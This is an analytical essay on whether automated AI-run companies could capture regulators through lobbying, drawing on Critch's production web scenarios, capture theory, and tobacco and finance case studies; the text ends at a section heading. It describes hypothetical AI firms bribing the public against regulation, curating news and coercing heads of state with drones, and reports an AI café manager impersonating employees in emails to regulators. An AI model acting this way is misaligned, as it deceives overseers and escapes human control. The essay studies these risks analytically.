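# Could AI-run companies out-lobby people? Lobbying and regulatory capture in production web scenarios

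## What are the production web stories, and where does politics enter them?

A production web is an imagined network of automated companies, which AI systems manage and largely staff, whoever owns the shares. The companies trade with one another until they can run without outside human input. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher and former algorithmic stock trader, published the idea in March 2021. In his stories, the companies make people richer for a time, governments fail to regulate them, and humanity eventually dies out. The failure is as much political as technical, because for a long while a capable government could still have stopped the companies. The stories raise, but mostly leave open, the question of whether automated companies could cause that political failure themselves through lobbying, campaign money and the support of people who profit from them.

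### The story, step by step

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells the story in four versions, 1a to 1d. In version 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology firms use it to build "management assistants", software that reads a company's cash flows, workflows, messages and office relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them, and can even settle some quarrels. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Nobody has to order this, because companies that keep people in their decisions fall behind those that don't.

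The most automated firms close deals fastest, and they form a small economy, trading with one another in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. It also includes a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Together, these companies can supply everything they need. One of them adapts the management software to do engineering, including upgrades to itself. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these companies, who leave on very generous terms. Each company's goal is, loosely, to maximise production in its industry. Its actual goal is encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters, which was trained early in the boom to produce good business results.

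Meanwhile, people can buy a great many goods at very low prices. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies' transactions, so the companies switch to purely digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they would need for an audit. Even the companies' own boards cannot tell whether the firms are serving humanity or "merely appeasing" it. The courts don't help, because competition law in the story is based on consumer welfare, and it is hard to prove that consumers are being harmed when goods are so cheap and plentiful. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are at odds with human survival, the factories are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to appease anyone. Arable land, drinking water and finally oxygen dwindle until people cannot survive.

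### Four versions of the same political failure

Version 1b changes the order of events so that programmers lose their jobs before managers do. The politics are the same as in 1a. Instead of retelling them, Critch inserts a note that governments fail to regulate the companies.

Governments resist the companies more effectively in version 1c. Some banks automate themselves and keep the companies' business, so regulators can still trace the companies' money. They use this to demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend, how the spending relates to their business objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. But competition between countries undoes this regulation. Some governments loosen their rules to attract production web companies, and their output and exports boom. Stricter countries then loosen their own rules or become less important. Later, some people ask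 officials to shut the companies down and return to a more human-centred economy. Governments find that they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive.

Version 1d runs much faster, with factories spreading over the Earth early in the second year, and it is the only version in which companies do anything resembling politics. These companies are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are programs that hold money and carry out contracts by themselves. Around the third month, one of them starts a set of anonymous news sites, which publish true but damaging information about existing companies, timed to make those companies more willing to deal. Other DAOs copy it. In the second half of the year, a rich DAO buys control of major real estate companies, hires about 100,000 carpenters and builds 10,000 free houses a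 day, rising to 100,000 a day as robots take over the work. House prices fall, so many homeowners are given free cars, yachts and sometimes new houses "to deter them from regulatory opposition". Other DAOs subsidise the building because they benefit when the public thinks better of DAOs in general, and almost everyone reads news that DAOs have selected to show the new economy in a good light. A few officials are worried, but the DAOs look like a benefit rather than a threat such as a pandemic, and governments are slow to act together. At the start of the second year, a DAO brokers an agreement among the heads of state of every nuclear power to scrap their nuclear weapons, after armed drones visit some of them to pressure them to comply.

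Critch's stories contain hardly any lobbying in the ordinary sense of trying to influence laws, rules or officials' decisions by argument, information, access or pressure. No company in 1a or 1b approaches a government. In 1c the companies go where the rules are looser, and governments decide for themselves how to respond. In 1d the gifts and friendly news affect officials only indirectly, through the public, and the only negotiation with heads of state is about nuclear weapons and is backed by armed drones. Nobody in any version answers a consultation, pays for a candidate's advertisements or hires a former minister. The idea that AI-run companies might out-lobby people is therefore an extension of the stories.

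Lobbying fits naturally into these stories. In most real countries, the reporting rules of version 1c would go through months or years of drafting and consultation, during which the companies could try to weaken them, and loosening them later would require a vote. But the stories also describe automated companies escaping regulation without any lobbying, because of their speed, unreadable accounts and cheap goods, and because of rivalry between governments. Evidence that AI-run firms would be poor lobbyists would therefore rule out only one route to the stories' ending.

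### Why Critch told it four times

Critch used the repetition to draw attention to what he called robust agent-agnostic processes, social processes that reach the same result whichever people, firms or machines carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different moments without changing where the group ends up. In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Whatever is slower or costlier, whether a manager, a programmer or a bank, gives way to something faster, in whatever order. Critch applied the same reasoning to the state, writing that it does not matter how or when governments and banks fall behind in tracking and regulating the companies, only that they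 eventually do. Lobbying would be one more way for that to happen.

If the process is robust, reforming or closing a single company achieves little, since a competitor takes its place. Critch thought it worthwhile to give each AI system better aims, but he also wanted to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and help firms deal with one another more cooperatively. Much of that would be work for legislatures, regulators and treaties, so the remedy would depend on the same institutions whose failure the stories assume. Critch acknowledged that robust processes can also be benign, citing a proposal for a market in which regulators compete to find the best ways of controlling AI risks.

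The four versions illustrate robustness but do not demonstrate it. One reviewer, who ranked the post among the most important on its subject, objected that Critch has a large part of the economy always making the most efficient change, when big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt. That objection matters especially for politics, because public backlash is a common way for new regulation to start. Another reviewer thought that the greatest dangers come from AI systems with aims of their own and that the stories distract from those dangers. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked why companies loyal to their shareholders would behave this way.

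### Money into policy, and policy into money

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) supplies much of the political argument that Critch's stories leave out. It argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons: people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems need people. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, officials and soldiers cannot neglect them indefinitely. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state without it. States that live on oil revenue give some idea of what that would be like, since they need less from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the military. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that lives on taxes from AI profits to drift the same way.

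Their account of the feedback between wealth and policy bears most directly on lobbying. A company that gains by replacing people with AI also gains if the state and the public allow it to. As it automates, it grows richer and uses part of its new economic power to shape policy and opinion, and friendlier policy makes it richer again. It does this through lobbying, campaign donations and sometimes outright corruption, with the tobacco industry as the historical example. They add that politicians may favour an economically powerful group even without any effort from the company, simply to keep their own constituencies prosperous.

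This could all happen without a plan or a power grab by an AI system. Kulveit and colleagues argued that people and institutions following their local incentives would be enough to cause it. They noted that companies that build AI already have reason to resist some forms of regulation to protect future profits, and that states already have reason to race one another in AI research.

Kulveit and colleagues argued that influence between states, markets and culture has no built-in preference for human interests, so even a government still answerable to voters may not restrain an economy that has stopped serving them. When a state supervises an industry, the industry can use the same contacts to influence the state. Corrective measures can also backfire. If the state taxes AI companies and distributes the proceeds, citizens who once funded the government come to depend on its payments, and they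 lose some of their leverage over it just when they need it.

The argument's weak point is that nobody estimates how much further profit a company would gain by spending part of each extra dollar it earns on influence. Suppose a company earns an extra dollar, spends some of it on influence, and gets friendlier rules worth fifty cents in further profit. Spending part of that fifty cents brings in another twenty-five, and the gains keep shrinking until the total, including the original dollar, approaches two dollars. If each round instead returned at least as much as the one before, the gains would continue until something outside the loop stopped them. Incentives explain the direction of the effect but not its size, which determines whether automated companies would gain a modest advantage or a permanent one. Kulveit and colleagues wanted researchers to track how far AI takes part in lobbying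 and financial regulation, as part of watching how change in one system affects the others.

Critch treats the scenario as a real possibility. In a later essay, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, he gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction, most probably through the automation of whole industries. This figure is one researcher's judgement and is not based on a calculation of political influence.

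### The political machinery

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own efforts, steadily shifts its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The term refers to a pattern, so a single lost vote or weak rule does not amount to capture.

In the United States, federal agencies write many of their rules through notice and comment, a procedure in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts written comments from anyone, and must consider them before it decides. If the regulators in version 1c had been American, they would normally have had to put their reporting requirements through this procedure, and the companies could have submitted as much technical material as they liked. Capture might then have produced a report that every company could fill in without giving officials any useful information.

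A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It can pay for advertisements that praise or attack a candidate, as long as it does not coordinate with candidates or their campaigns.

### Who is doing the lobbying?

"AI lobbying" can refer to three situations, each of which calls for different evidence. In the most common, people lobby using AI as a tool. *Heaven nightclub*, a note by the London barristers' chambers 11KBW, concerns a small and crude example. Westminster City Council was reviewing the licence of a famous LGBT club when it received a petition and a large number of AI-generated objections, sent by encrypted email, which called the club a blight on the area. If the councillors had believed the objections, the club could have lost much of its licence or closed. They heard evidence on whether the objectors existed and whether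 the complaints were true, and discounted the objections. Although AI wrote the text, a person had chosen the target and could be convicted: in April 2026, a local businessman admitted in court that he had produced two of the emails with AI, and pleaded guilty to a false-statement offence.

Lobbying by AI developers on AI policy is a separate matter. Their lobbyists may all be human and write every word themselves. AI is the subject of the law they want to shape, and they are protecting their profits, as companies usually do when they lobby.

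An automated company that lobbied on its own account would differ from both. Software would decide what the company wanted from the government and how to get it, perhaps with no person reviewing either decision. Almost all the evidence concerns human-run firms and AI developers, and only some of it applies to automated companies. A machine-written submission that sways an official when a human-run firm sends it would probably also sway that official if an automated company sent it. But the conduct of human-run firms only partly shows what an automated company would want, whether anything would restrain it and whether the law would let it take part.

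No business in late 2026 came close to what Critch described, and the closest were experiments. The San Francisco start-up Skyfall AI had bought three small online businesses and assigned Steve, a network of software agents, to run them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reported that monthly revenue had risen 127.7 per cent at one business and was 3 per cent below its level at purchase at another, while the third was too new to judge. Skyfall AI advertised Steve as the world's first AI chief executive, but a human owner still set the direction and had the final say on critical decisions. Andon Labs, also of San Francisco, went further with a shop in that city and a café in Stockholm, which Fortune (2026) described as having no human decision-makers, only human staff for the physical work. People were still involved in some decisions, however.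 *On Running a Real Business*, a page on the shop's website in the voice of its AI manager, says the manager makes most daily decisions alone and takes harder ones to "the Board". Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reported that when the manager recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Neither the shop nor the café looked likely to dominate a market. AP (2026) reported that in May the café had taken a little over $5,700 since mid-April and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. A visitor's account in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) said the shop was losing money fast in September.

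Running a café brings an AI manager into contact with the authorities. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that Mona, the Andon Labs agent in Stockholm, applied to the police for a permit and listed registering the food business as an urgent task. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that within two weeks Mona had also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. This deception in the course of routine business is a reason to ask how such a system would behave with a law at stake. In applying for a permit, however, Mona was asking officials to apply a rule, whereas a lobbyist would try to change it. The reports on Skyfall and Andon Labs document no case of an AI-run company lobbying on its own behalf.

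## How does an industry capture its regulator?

The theory of regulatory capture grew out of the study of human-run industries. It seeks to explain why industries in a democracy often get the rules they want, even though consumers and workers far outnumber the owners of any industry.

### Why small groups organise and large ones don't

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, disputed the common assumption in the social sciences that people with a shared interest will act together to further it. Suppose a tariff on imports would benefit every grower of some crop, including those who paid nothing towards the campaign for it. One farmer's dues will hardly ever decide the outcome, so a farmer who cares only about income keeps the money. If all of them reason this way, there is no campaign, even though every farmer wants the tariff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free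 Rider Problem* treats this as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each person does better by not paying, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had paid.

Small groups can escape the trap because each member gets a larger share of the benefit of whatever it does for the group. Olson's *collective action* (2008), a dictionary entry that restates the theory, explains that this share is a tenth in a group of ten identical members and a millionth in a group of a million. A handful of firms can also watch one another and bargain over who pays. One very large firm may even find it worthwhile to pay for a campaign alone, while its smaller rivals benefit for free. Economists therefore expect concentrated interests, which are large stakes in a few hands, to beat diffuse interests, which are small stakes spread over many people.

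Some large groups do organise, usually by offering members something that non-members can't have. Unions have made membership a condition of employment. Farm organisations have collected dues from the rebates that cooperatives pay their customers, and doctors' associations provide journals, insurance and referrals. Their lobbying is a by-product of these services. Consumers and the unemployed have few such incentives to organise, and Olson knew of no major country in which most consumers belonged to an organisation that worked mainly for them. His theory explains less well why people give money to environmental campaigns and get nothing back. Olson allowed for altruism but thought it seldom mattered in practice, at least where money was at stake.

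### What industries get from the state

An organised industry can ask the state to use its power to coerce people, which no company can lawfully do itself. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) lists four ways an industry might want the state to use this power: paying subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back rival products (as butter producers would like it to do with margarine), and enforcing fixed prices. Keeping competitors out is often better for an industry than a subsidy, because newcomers would claim a share of the subsidy. When the paper was published, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let any new trunk airline start since 1938. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit.

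Stigler described regulatory capture as a purchase. Parties need votes and resources, and an industry can provide both, through campaign contributions, fund-raising, jobs for party workers and efforts to persuade the public. Voters would have to follow a great many policies, and each costs them too little to be worth the effort. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies and earns little gratitude from anyone else. Stigler also concluded, in a point that matters for AI, that anything that makes it easier for citizens to get information and express their wishes should weaken this bias towards industry.

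Stigler's best evidence came from the limits that every American state placed on the size and weight of trucks in the early 1930s. The railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks, so they had reason to want the limits low. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the 48 states, the limits were higher where farmers had more trucks, where rail journeys were longer (which made trucks less of a threat) and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheeled trucks, so even in this test the railways were only one of several influences. A second test, on when states began to license barbers, vets and other occupations, gave weak results, and Stigler admitted that more than half of its coefficients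 were not statistically significant.

Stigler's theory is now known as capture theory, although he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, thought Stigler's theory the most promising available but found significant weaknesses in its reasoning and evidence. A retrospective essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the faults of Stigler's article.

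Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, treated capture as a matter of degree in a 1976 model where the regulator wants political support from any source. Letting an industry charge higher prices wins support from the firms and loses it among their customers. Each further increase wins a little less support and loses a little more, so the regulator stops at a price between the competitive level and the one a monopolist would choose. When the industry's costs fall, the regulator has reason to share the savings between firms and customers. An automated industry with rapidly falling costs could therefore have both high profits and contented customers under the same regulator, which is roughly the situation in the early years of Critch's stories.

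Peltzman has since restated Stigler's claim in less absolute terms. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule can do good on balance and still favour big firms. For example, large companies can more easily afford the high cost of proving that a new drug is safe and effective, and many small banks disappeared under the compliance costs of the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010.

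### Free staff work, too much information and a shared outlook

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is odd if their job is to buy votes or change minds. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff suggested that lobbyists are in effect unpaid staff. A legislator cares about more issues than the office has time for. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft amendments and news of how colleagues will vote saves the office time on one of those issues, so the legislator does more on it without changing any opinion. Language models are good at much of this work, so a company with AI tools could do it for all its allies, whether people or software ran the company. This would help a legislator less if their own office used the same tools.

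An industry can also gain influence by supplying more technical material than a regulator or rival groups can check. The law professor Wendy Wagner called this information capture in 2010. Under notice and comment, a company can sue if an agency ignores a serious point, and nothing limits how much anyone may submit, so officials have to work through whatever arrives. Groups with small budgets can't keep up with the detail and drop out, which leaves the officials arguing mainly with the industry.

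In the best recent test on AI rules, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and counted the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as comments from businesses. Trade associations, which usually speak for businesses, cited about 1.7 times as many, and cited legal sources especially often. But Wagner was worried about sheer volume, which a comparison at equal length doesn't measure. The study also left out reports attached to comments, where a company might put a large amount of technical material. The results are therefore evidence that businesses don't overwhelm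 officials with citations, but they don't show whether businesses do so with the amount of material they submit.

An official may also come to see the world as the industry does without being pressured. James Kwak, a law professor who studied the 2008 financial crisis, called this cultural capture and traced it to three sources: regulators may see themselves as part of the same group as the people they regulate, look up to them, or know them socially. All three depend on people, and an automated company would have no chief executive for officials to admire or have dinner with unless it hired someone for the purpose or its human owners stepped in. Officials might still defer to its software as the best available expert, which would be a new form of cultural capture.

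### When agreement isn't capture

An observer can't infer capture just because a rule favours the industry. Suppose the regulators in version 1c had let companies file short reports instead of long ones. The companies might have worn the regulators down, or the regulators might have found that nobody read the long reports. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), set a stricter test. An investigator should first say what the public interest required, and then show that the rule moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. The investigator must also show that the industry intended this and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

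The last part is hard to prove even when a company keeps emails and minutes. It would be harder with an automated company whose goals are encoded in a large network of parameters, because it isn't clear what would count as the company's intention. The test also excludes the unprompted favours that Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to do for a rich industry. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, those favours aren't capture, even if they lead to the same rule that capture would have produced.

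### A worked example

Suppose a decision is worth $200 million to each of five firms and costs 100 million people $15 each. The firms would gain $1 billion and the people would lose $1.5 billion, so the decision does more harm than good. Economists often model lobbying over such a decision as a lottery, following Gordon Tullock. Each side buys tickets with money and effort, and its chance of winning equals its share of the tickets.

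If the firms spend x1 and the people spend x2, the firms win with probability x1/(x1 + x2). Each side spends until another dollar would raise its expected winnings by only a dollar. If winning is worth V1 to the firms and V2 to the people, the firms stop when V1·x2/(x1 + x2)² = 1, and the people stop when V2·x1/(x1 + x2)² = 1. Dividing one equation by the other gives x1/x2 = V1/V2, so the two sides spend in proportion to their stakes. The firms therefore win with probability V1/(V1 + V2).

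If each side acts as one, the firms spend $240 million, the people spend $360 million ($3.60 each), and the firms win 40 per cent of the time. If each person decides separately, however, anyone who contributes bears the whole cost of the contribution and saves at most $15, so the 100 million people together spend only as much as one person with $15 to lose. The firms then win almost every time, and in the model they spend only about $15 to do it. That figure is unrealistic, but an industry without opponents does have little need to spend, so a small lobbying budget is poor evidence that an industry has little influence.

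| Situation | Firms' effective stake | People's effective stake | Firms' chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides fully organised | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | 40% |
| Firms act separately, people organised | $200 million | $1.5 billion | 12% |
| Firms organised, a tenth of the people organised | $1 billion | $150 million | 87% |
| Firms organised, people not | $1 billion | $15 | over 99.9999% |
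| Both organised, advocacy ten times cheaper for firms only | $10 billion | $1.5 billion | 87% |
| Both organised, advocacy ten times cheaper for both | $10 billion | $15 billion | 40% |

If one side can get the same advocacy for a tenth of the money, it fights as though it had ten times as much to win. If the two sides started with equal stakes and costs, its chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent (10/11). If both sides get the same cut, their chances and spending stay the same, but officials receive ten times as much material. If Wagner is right, that could hurt whichever side is less able to deal with the other's submissions.

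In the example, a tenfold cut in the cost of advocacy for the firms alone does as much damage to the people as losing nine-tenths of their organised members. Cheaper advocacy hardly helps people who stay unorganised, because it raises their effective stake only from $15 to $150, against $1 billion. Software that helped millions of them act together would do far more than software that wrote each of them a better letter, though it is uncertain whether people's own AI could organise them. Firms also need to organise, since a production web might contain thousands of automated companies, each with an incentive to leave the lobbying to the others. In this model, automation matters when one side has better or cheaper tools than the other, or when it changes who can act together.

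The exact percentages depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that doubling a side's effort relative to its opponent's doubles its odds. If influence had diminishing returns, cheaper advocacy would have less effect. For example, if the odds rose only with the square root of relative effort, the tenfold cut in cost would give one of two equal sides a 76 per cent chance of winning instead of 91. The model also leaves out elections and officials' own opinions. It assumes that both sides can raise whatever money they need and that true arguments are no more effective than false ones. One side wins a single decision outright, whereas Peltzman's regulator would probably give each side something. The assumption that people never organise without a personal reward is also too pessimistic.

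### AI developers and AI policy

The human-run companies that develop AI fit Olson's description of a small group well. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards monopoly, because these models cost a great deal to train and very little to run. Vipra and Korinek expected one or a few producers to lead the market, and warned that this concentration might increase regulatory capture.

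*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Interviewees brought up agenda-setting most often, in 15 interviews. It includes telling officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China and steering debates into technical detail, where the companies know more than anyone else. Ordinary advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews. Influence over academics, who often depend on industry for money and computing power, came up in ten, and withholding or selectively releasing information came up in nine. The media and the companies' high status came up in seven each, and one interviewee said some officials wanted to be close to "the cool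 tech CEO".

Experts described several of the older mechanisms in the interviews. A few mentioned government posts that exist only because outsiders pay for them, including technical jobs in Congress, which is close to a literal version of Hall and Deardorff's subsidy. A former congressional staffer thought that having more technical experts made an office less likely to back the most extreme kinds of regulation. Only one interview brought up information overload, and nobody thought that officials identified with the AI industry as Kwak had described in finance. These counts reflect what 17 sets of experts thought important and don't measure how much any channel changed a law.

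An automated company could use some of these channels more easily than others. It could frame an issue or hold back data without human staff. Hiring former officials and cultivating friendships would be harder, and it could not draw on the prestige of a famous founder unless it had a human founder.

Stigler would have expected big AI developers to seek rules that keep out smaller competitors. Most of the experts feared instead that the industry would get weak rules or none, and only three interviews mentioned using regulation against competitors. One expert said that barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argued that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out rivals, and added that many other interests could sway an AI regulator. Dickinson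 (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, instead draws on Olson and Stigler to argue that large technology companies would shape any special law on AI, so legislators should mostly leave AI to general law and the courts. But much of the industry also wants no special rules, and would get its way if none passed. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

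Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was captured in early 2024, although many worried about the industry's influence. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) were more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, which called on policymakers and the public to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hyping technology and "playing victim", and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape knowledge and public debate and to get around existing law. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first 25 articles, which came from the researchers' own collection on the subject, but in only 3 per cent of the 75 Reuters articles they sampled more systematically. These figures probably reflect what reporters see more than how often companies lobby.

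The labels also required a good deal of judgement. Two people read each article, and before discussing their differences they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how far capture occurs. Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that a company's actions had moved a particular rule away from the public interest, but a company that complains of unfair treatment in an interview may not have changed any rule.

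## How did tobacco, finance and fossil fuel companies shape the rules on themselves?

Tobacco companies, mortgage lenders and fossil fuel companies all resisted rules that would have cost them money, and researchers have studied their methods in unusual detail. People ran these companies, so their history isn't direct evidence about AI-run companies. The three industries are also a biased sample, since an industry that lobbies and loses rarely attracts so much research.

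### Tobacco and the manufacture of doubt

Two surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link in 1950. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes the industry's response. John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, persuaded the chief executives of the biggest American tobacco companies that they would do better to pay for science than to shun it. In 1954 he and the executives founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. The committee funded research and publicized scientists who doubted that smoking caused disease, so that smokers would think the question was still open.

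Much of the research that tobacco companies funded was real. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) describes covert studies, which the companies' lawyers controlled so that they could hide bad results, and "distracting" studies, which looked into other causes of cancer and heart disease. Peer review won't catch a distracting study, because the study can be sound and mislead only by drawing attention away from cigarettes. Paying leading academics to do the work also improved the companies' reputation and gave them respected allies.

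"Doubt is our product", says a 1969 document from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. The passage, quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, recommends doubt as the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind, and as a way to start a controversy. *The science of spin* lists others that have used similar methods: asbestos companies, makers of the insecticide DDT and the National Football League, which obscured the link between football and brain disease.

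In 1999 the US government sued the major cigarette makers under a law against racketeering, and federal judge Gladys Kessler tried the case. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that the companies had begun a joint campaign in the 1950s to deny the growing evidence against smoking, and had privately recognised that evidence before scientists reached a consensus in 1964. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, she also found that they had suppressed research and destroyed documents. She found no proof of the government's allegation that the companies had deliberately kept less dangerous cigarettes off the market. An appeals court unanimously upheld her finding of liability in 2009, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

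To prove capture, Carpenter and Moss require evidence of intent, among other things, and the judgment documents what the companies intended. It doesn't settle whether they changed the rules, because it was a fraud case about what they had told the public.

Britain offers better evidence of how the industry influenced the rules. The Royal College of Physicians published a report on smoking and health in 1962, but for decades afterwards British governments relied on voluntary agreements with the industry. Under the first, in 1972, cigarette packs carried "health hints" such as "leave a long stub". Health warnings became compulsory only in 1991, 29 years after the report, and had to cover 6 per cent of the pack. Britain introduced them to comply with a European directive that its government had opposed. Gilmore and colleagues report that a 1989 planning document shows tobacco companies knew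 the voluntary agreements were ineffective. The companies promoted the agreements to prevent binding rules and to gain access to governments and credibility with them.

Landman and Glantz (2009) describe how Philip Morris delayed a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) risk assessment of second-hand smoke for two and a half years, until December 1992. The company designed a "sand in the gears" strategy that a sympathetic congressman helped to carry out.

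Nobody can say how soon Britain would have acted without the companies. Ministers had their own reasons to wait, because many voters smoked and cigarettes brought in tax. The 1989 document is strong evidence of what the companies wanted and how they pursued it, but the 29 years are at best an upper limit on the delay they caused.

Governments later limited the tobacco industry's influence a good deal. A World Health Organization treaty, which countries began to negotiate in 1996, obliges them to protect health policy from tobacco companies, mainly by keeping the companies out of policymaking. Britain now has some of the most advanced tobacco controls in the world. But Gilmore and colleagues report that interference has increased again, as companies cite e-cigarettes and other new products to argue for a role in policymaking.

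The American courts were more lenient. During the trial, an appeals court ruled that the racketeering law could be used only to prevent future fraud, so Kessler could not take the companies' past profits or make them pay for a huge stop-smoking programme. She still ordered them to publish corrections about the dangers of smoking. According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, years of appeals and delay held these up until 2017 and 2018.

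### Finance and access to officials

Mortgage lenders had less to hide than cigarette makers, because nobody could be sure in 2005 that American house prices would collapse. In *A Fistful of Dollars*, Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011), three economists at the International Monetary Fund, compared the behaviour of lenders that lobbied with that of the rest. They matched lobbying reports with records covering about 90 per cent of American mortgage lending, by almost 9,000 lenders in 378 metropolitan areas. Lobbying reports list the bills concerned, so the economists could separate lobbying on mortgage lending and securitisation (selling loans on to investors) from lobbying on other subjects. The lenders they matched had spent roughly half a billion dollars lobbying on mortgage issues from 1999 to 2006.

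The lenders that lobbied on mortgage issues took more risk. The average loan across the sample was 1.97 times the borrower's income. The ratio was about 0.15 higher for the lobbying lenders, after allowing for differences in size, market share, borrowers' incomes and local conditions. Lenders that spent more on lobbying also expanded faster, and the proportion of their loans that they sold on rose faster. In 2008, more borrowers were behind on their payments in the areas where lobbying lenders had grown most relative to other lenders. The lobbying lenders' share prices did worse than expected when the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed, and better than expected when the government announced a bailout. These lenders received almost 60 per cent of the bailout money.

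Igan and colleagues don't claim that lobbying caused the risky lending, because lenders with a taste for risk may also have the most reason to lobby. But lobbying on other financial subjects, such as money laundering, was not associated with riskier loans, so the pattern isn't just due to big, well-connected lenders taking more risk. When a state passed a law against predatory lending, lenders that lobbied heavily reduced the size of their loans relative to borrowers' income more than other lenders did. This suggests that they would also have had more to lose from a federal law, but it doesn't show that their lobbying stopped one.

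The record in Congress is at best suggestive evidence of the industry's influence. From 1999 to 2006, 93 per cent of the bills that would have tightened the rules failed, while two important bills that encouraged looser lending passed. Citigroup spent $3 million in the first half of 2002 lobbying on several issues, including a bill against predatory lending that later failed. But most bills in Congress fail whether or not anyone lobbies against them, so the failure rate alone is weak evidence.

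The lenders may have believed what they told officials. Kwak's cultural capture could have worked this way, with bankers and regulators sharing a view of the housing market that neither group questioned. Igan and colleagues considered whether the lobbying lenders were simply too optimistic, and found two facts that don't fit that explanation. These lenders relaxed their standards most from 2005 to 2007, when signs of trouble were becoming visible. The rate at which they sold loans on also grew faster, whereas a lender confident in its loans would have wanted to keep them. The economists still could not separate honest error from an attempt to win favours.

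People also moved between the banks and the government. Henry Paulson ran the investment bank Goldman Sachs until 2006, then oversaw the 2008 bailout as Treasury secretary. A government needs officials who understand finance, especially in a crisis, but an official who hopes for a job at a bank has a reason to go easy on banks. Igan and colleagues cite research suggesting that politicians have given banks helpful regulation in exchange for a future non-executive post. Their own data don't track careers, so they can't show how much of the lenders' influence came from such moves.

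They did try to separate favours to particular lenders from rules that helped everyone, and concluded that the two contributed about equally to the link between lobbying and risk. Their estimate for the rules is shaky. Among lenders that did not lobby, they compared those that were already risky in 1999 with more cautious ones, and attributed the gap in their later lending to loose rules. But the risky lenders might have stayed riskier under any rules.

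After the crash, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created a regulator for consumer finance and made mortgage lenders check that borrowers could repay. The act left many details to regulators, so banks kept contesting it rule by rule. In 2018 Congress exempted many medium-sized banks from the strictest supervision.

### Fossil fuels and a blocked bill

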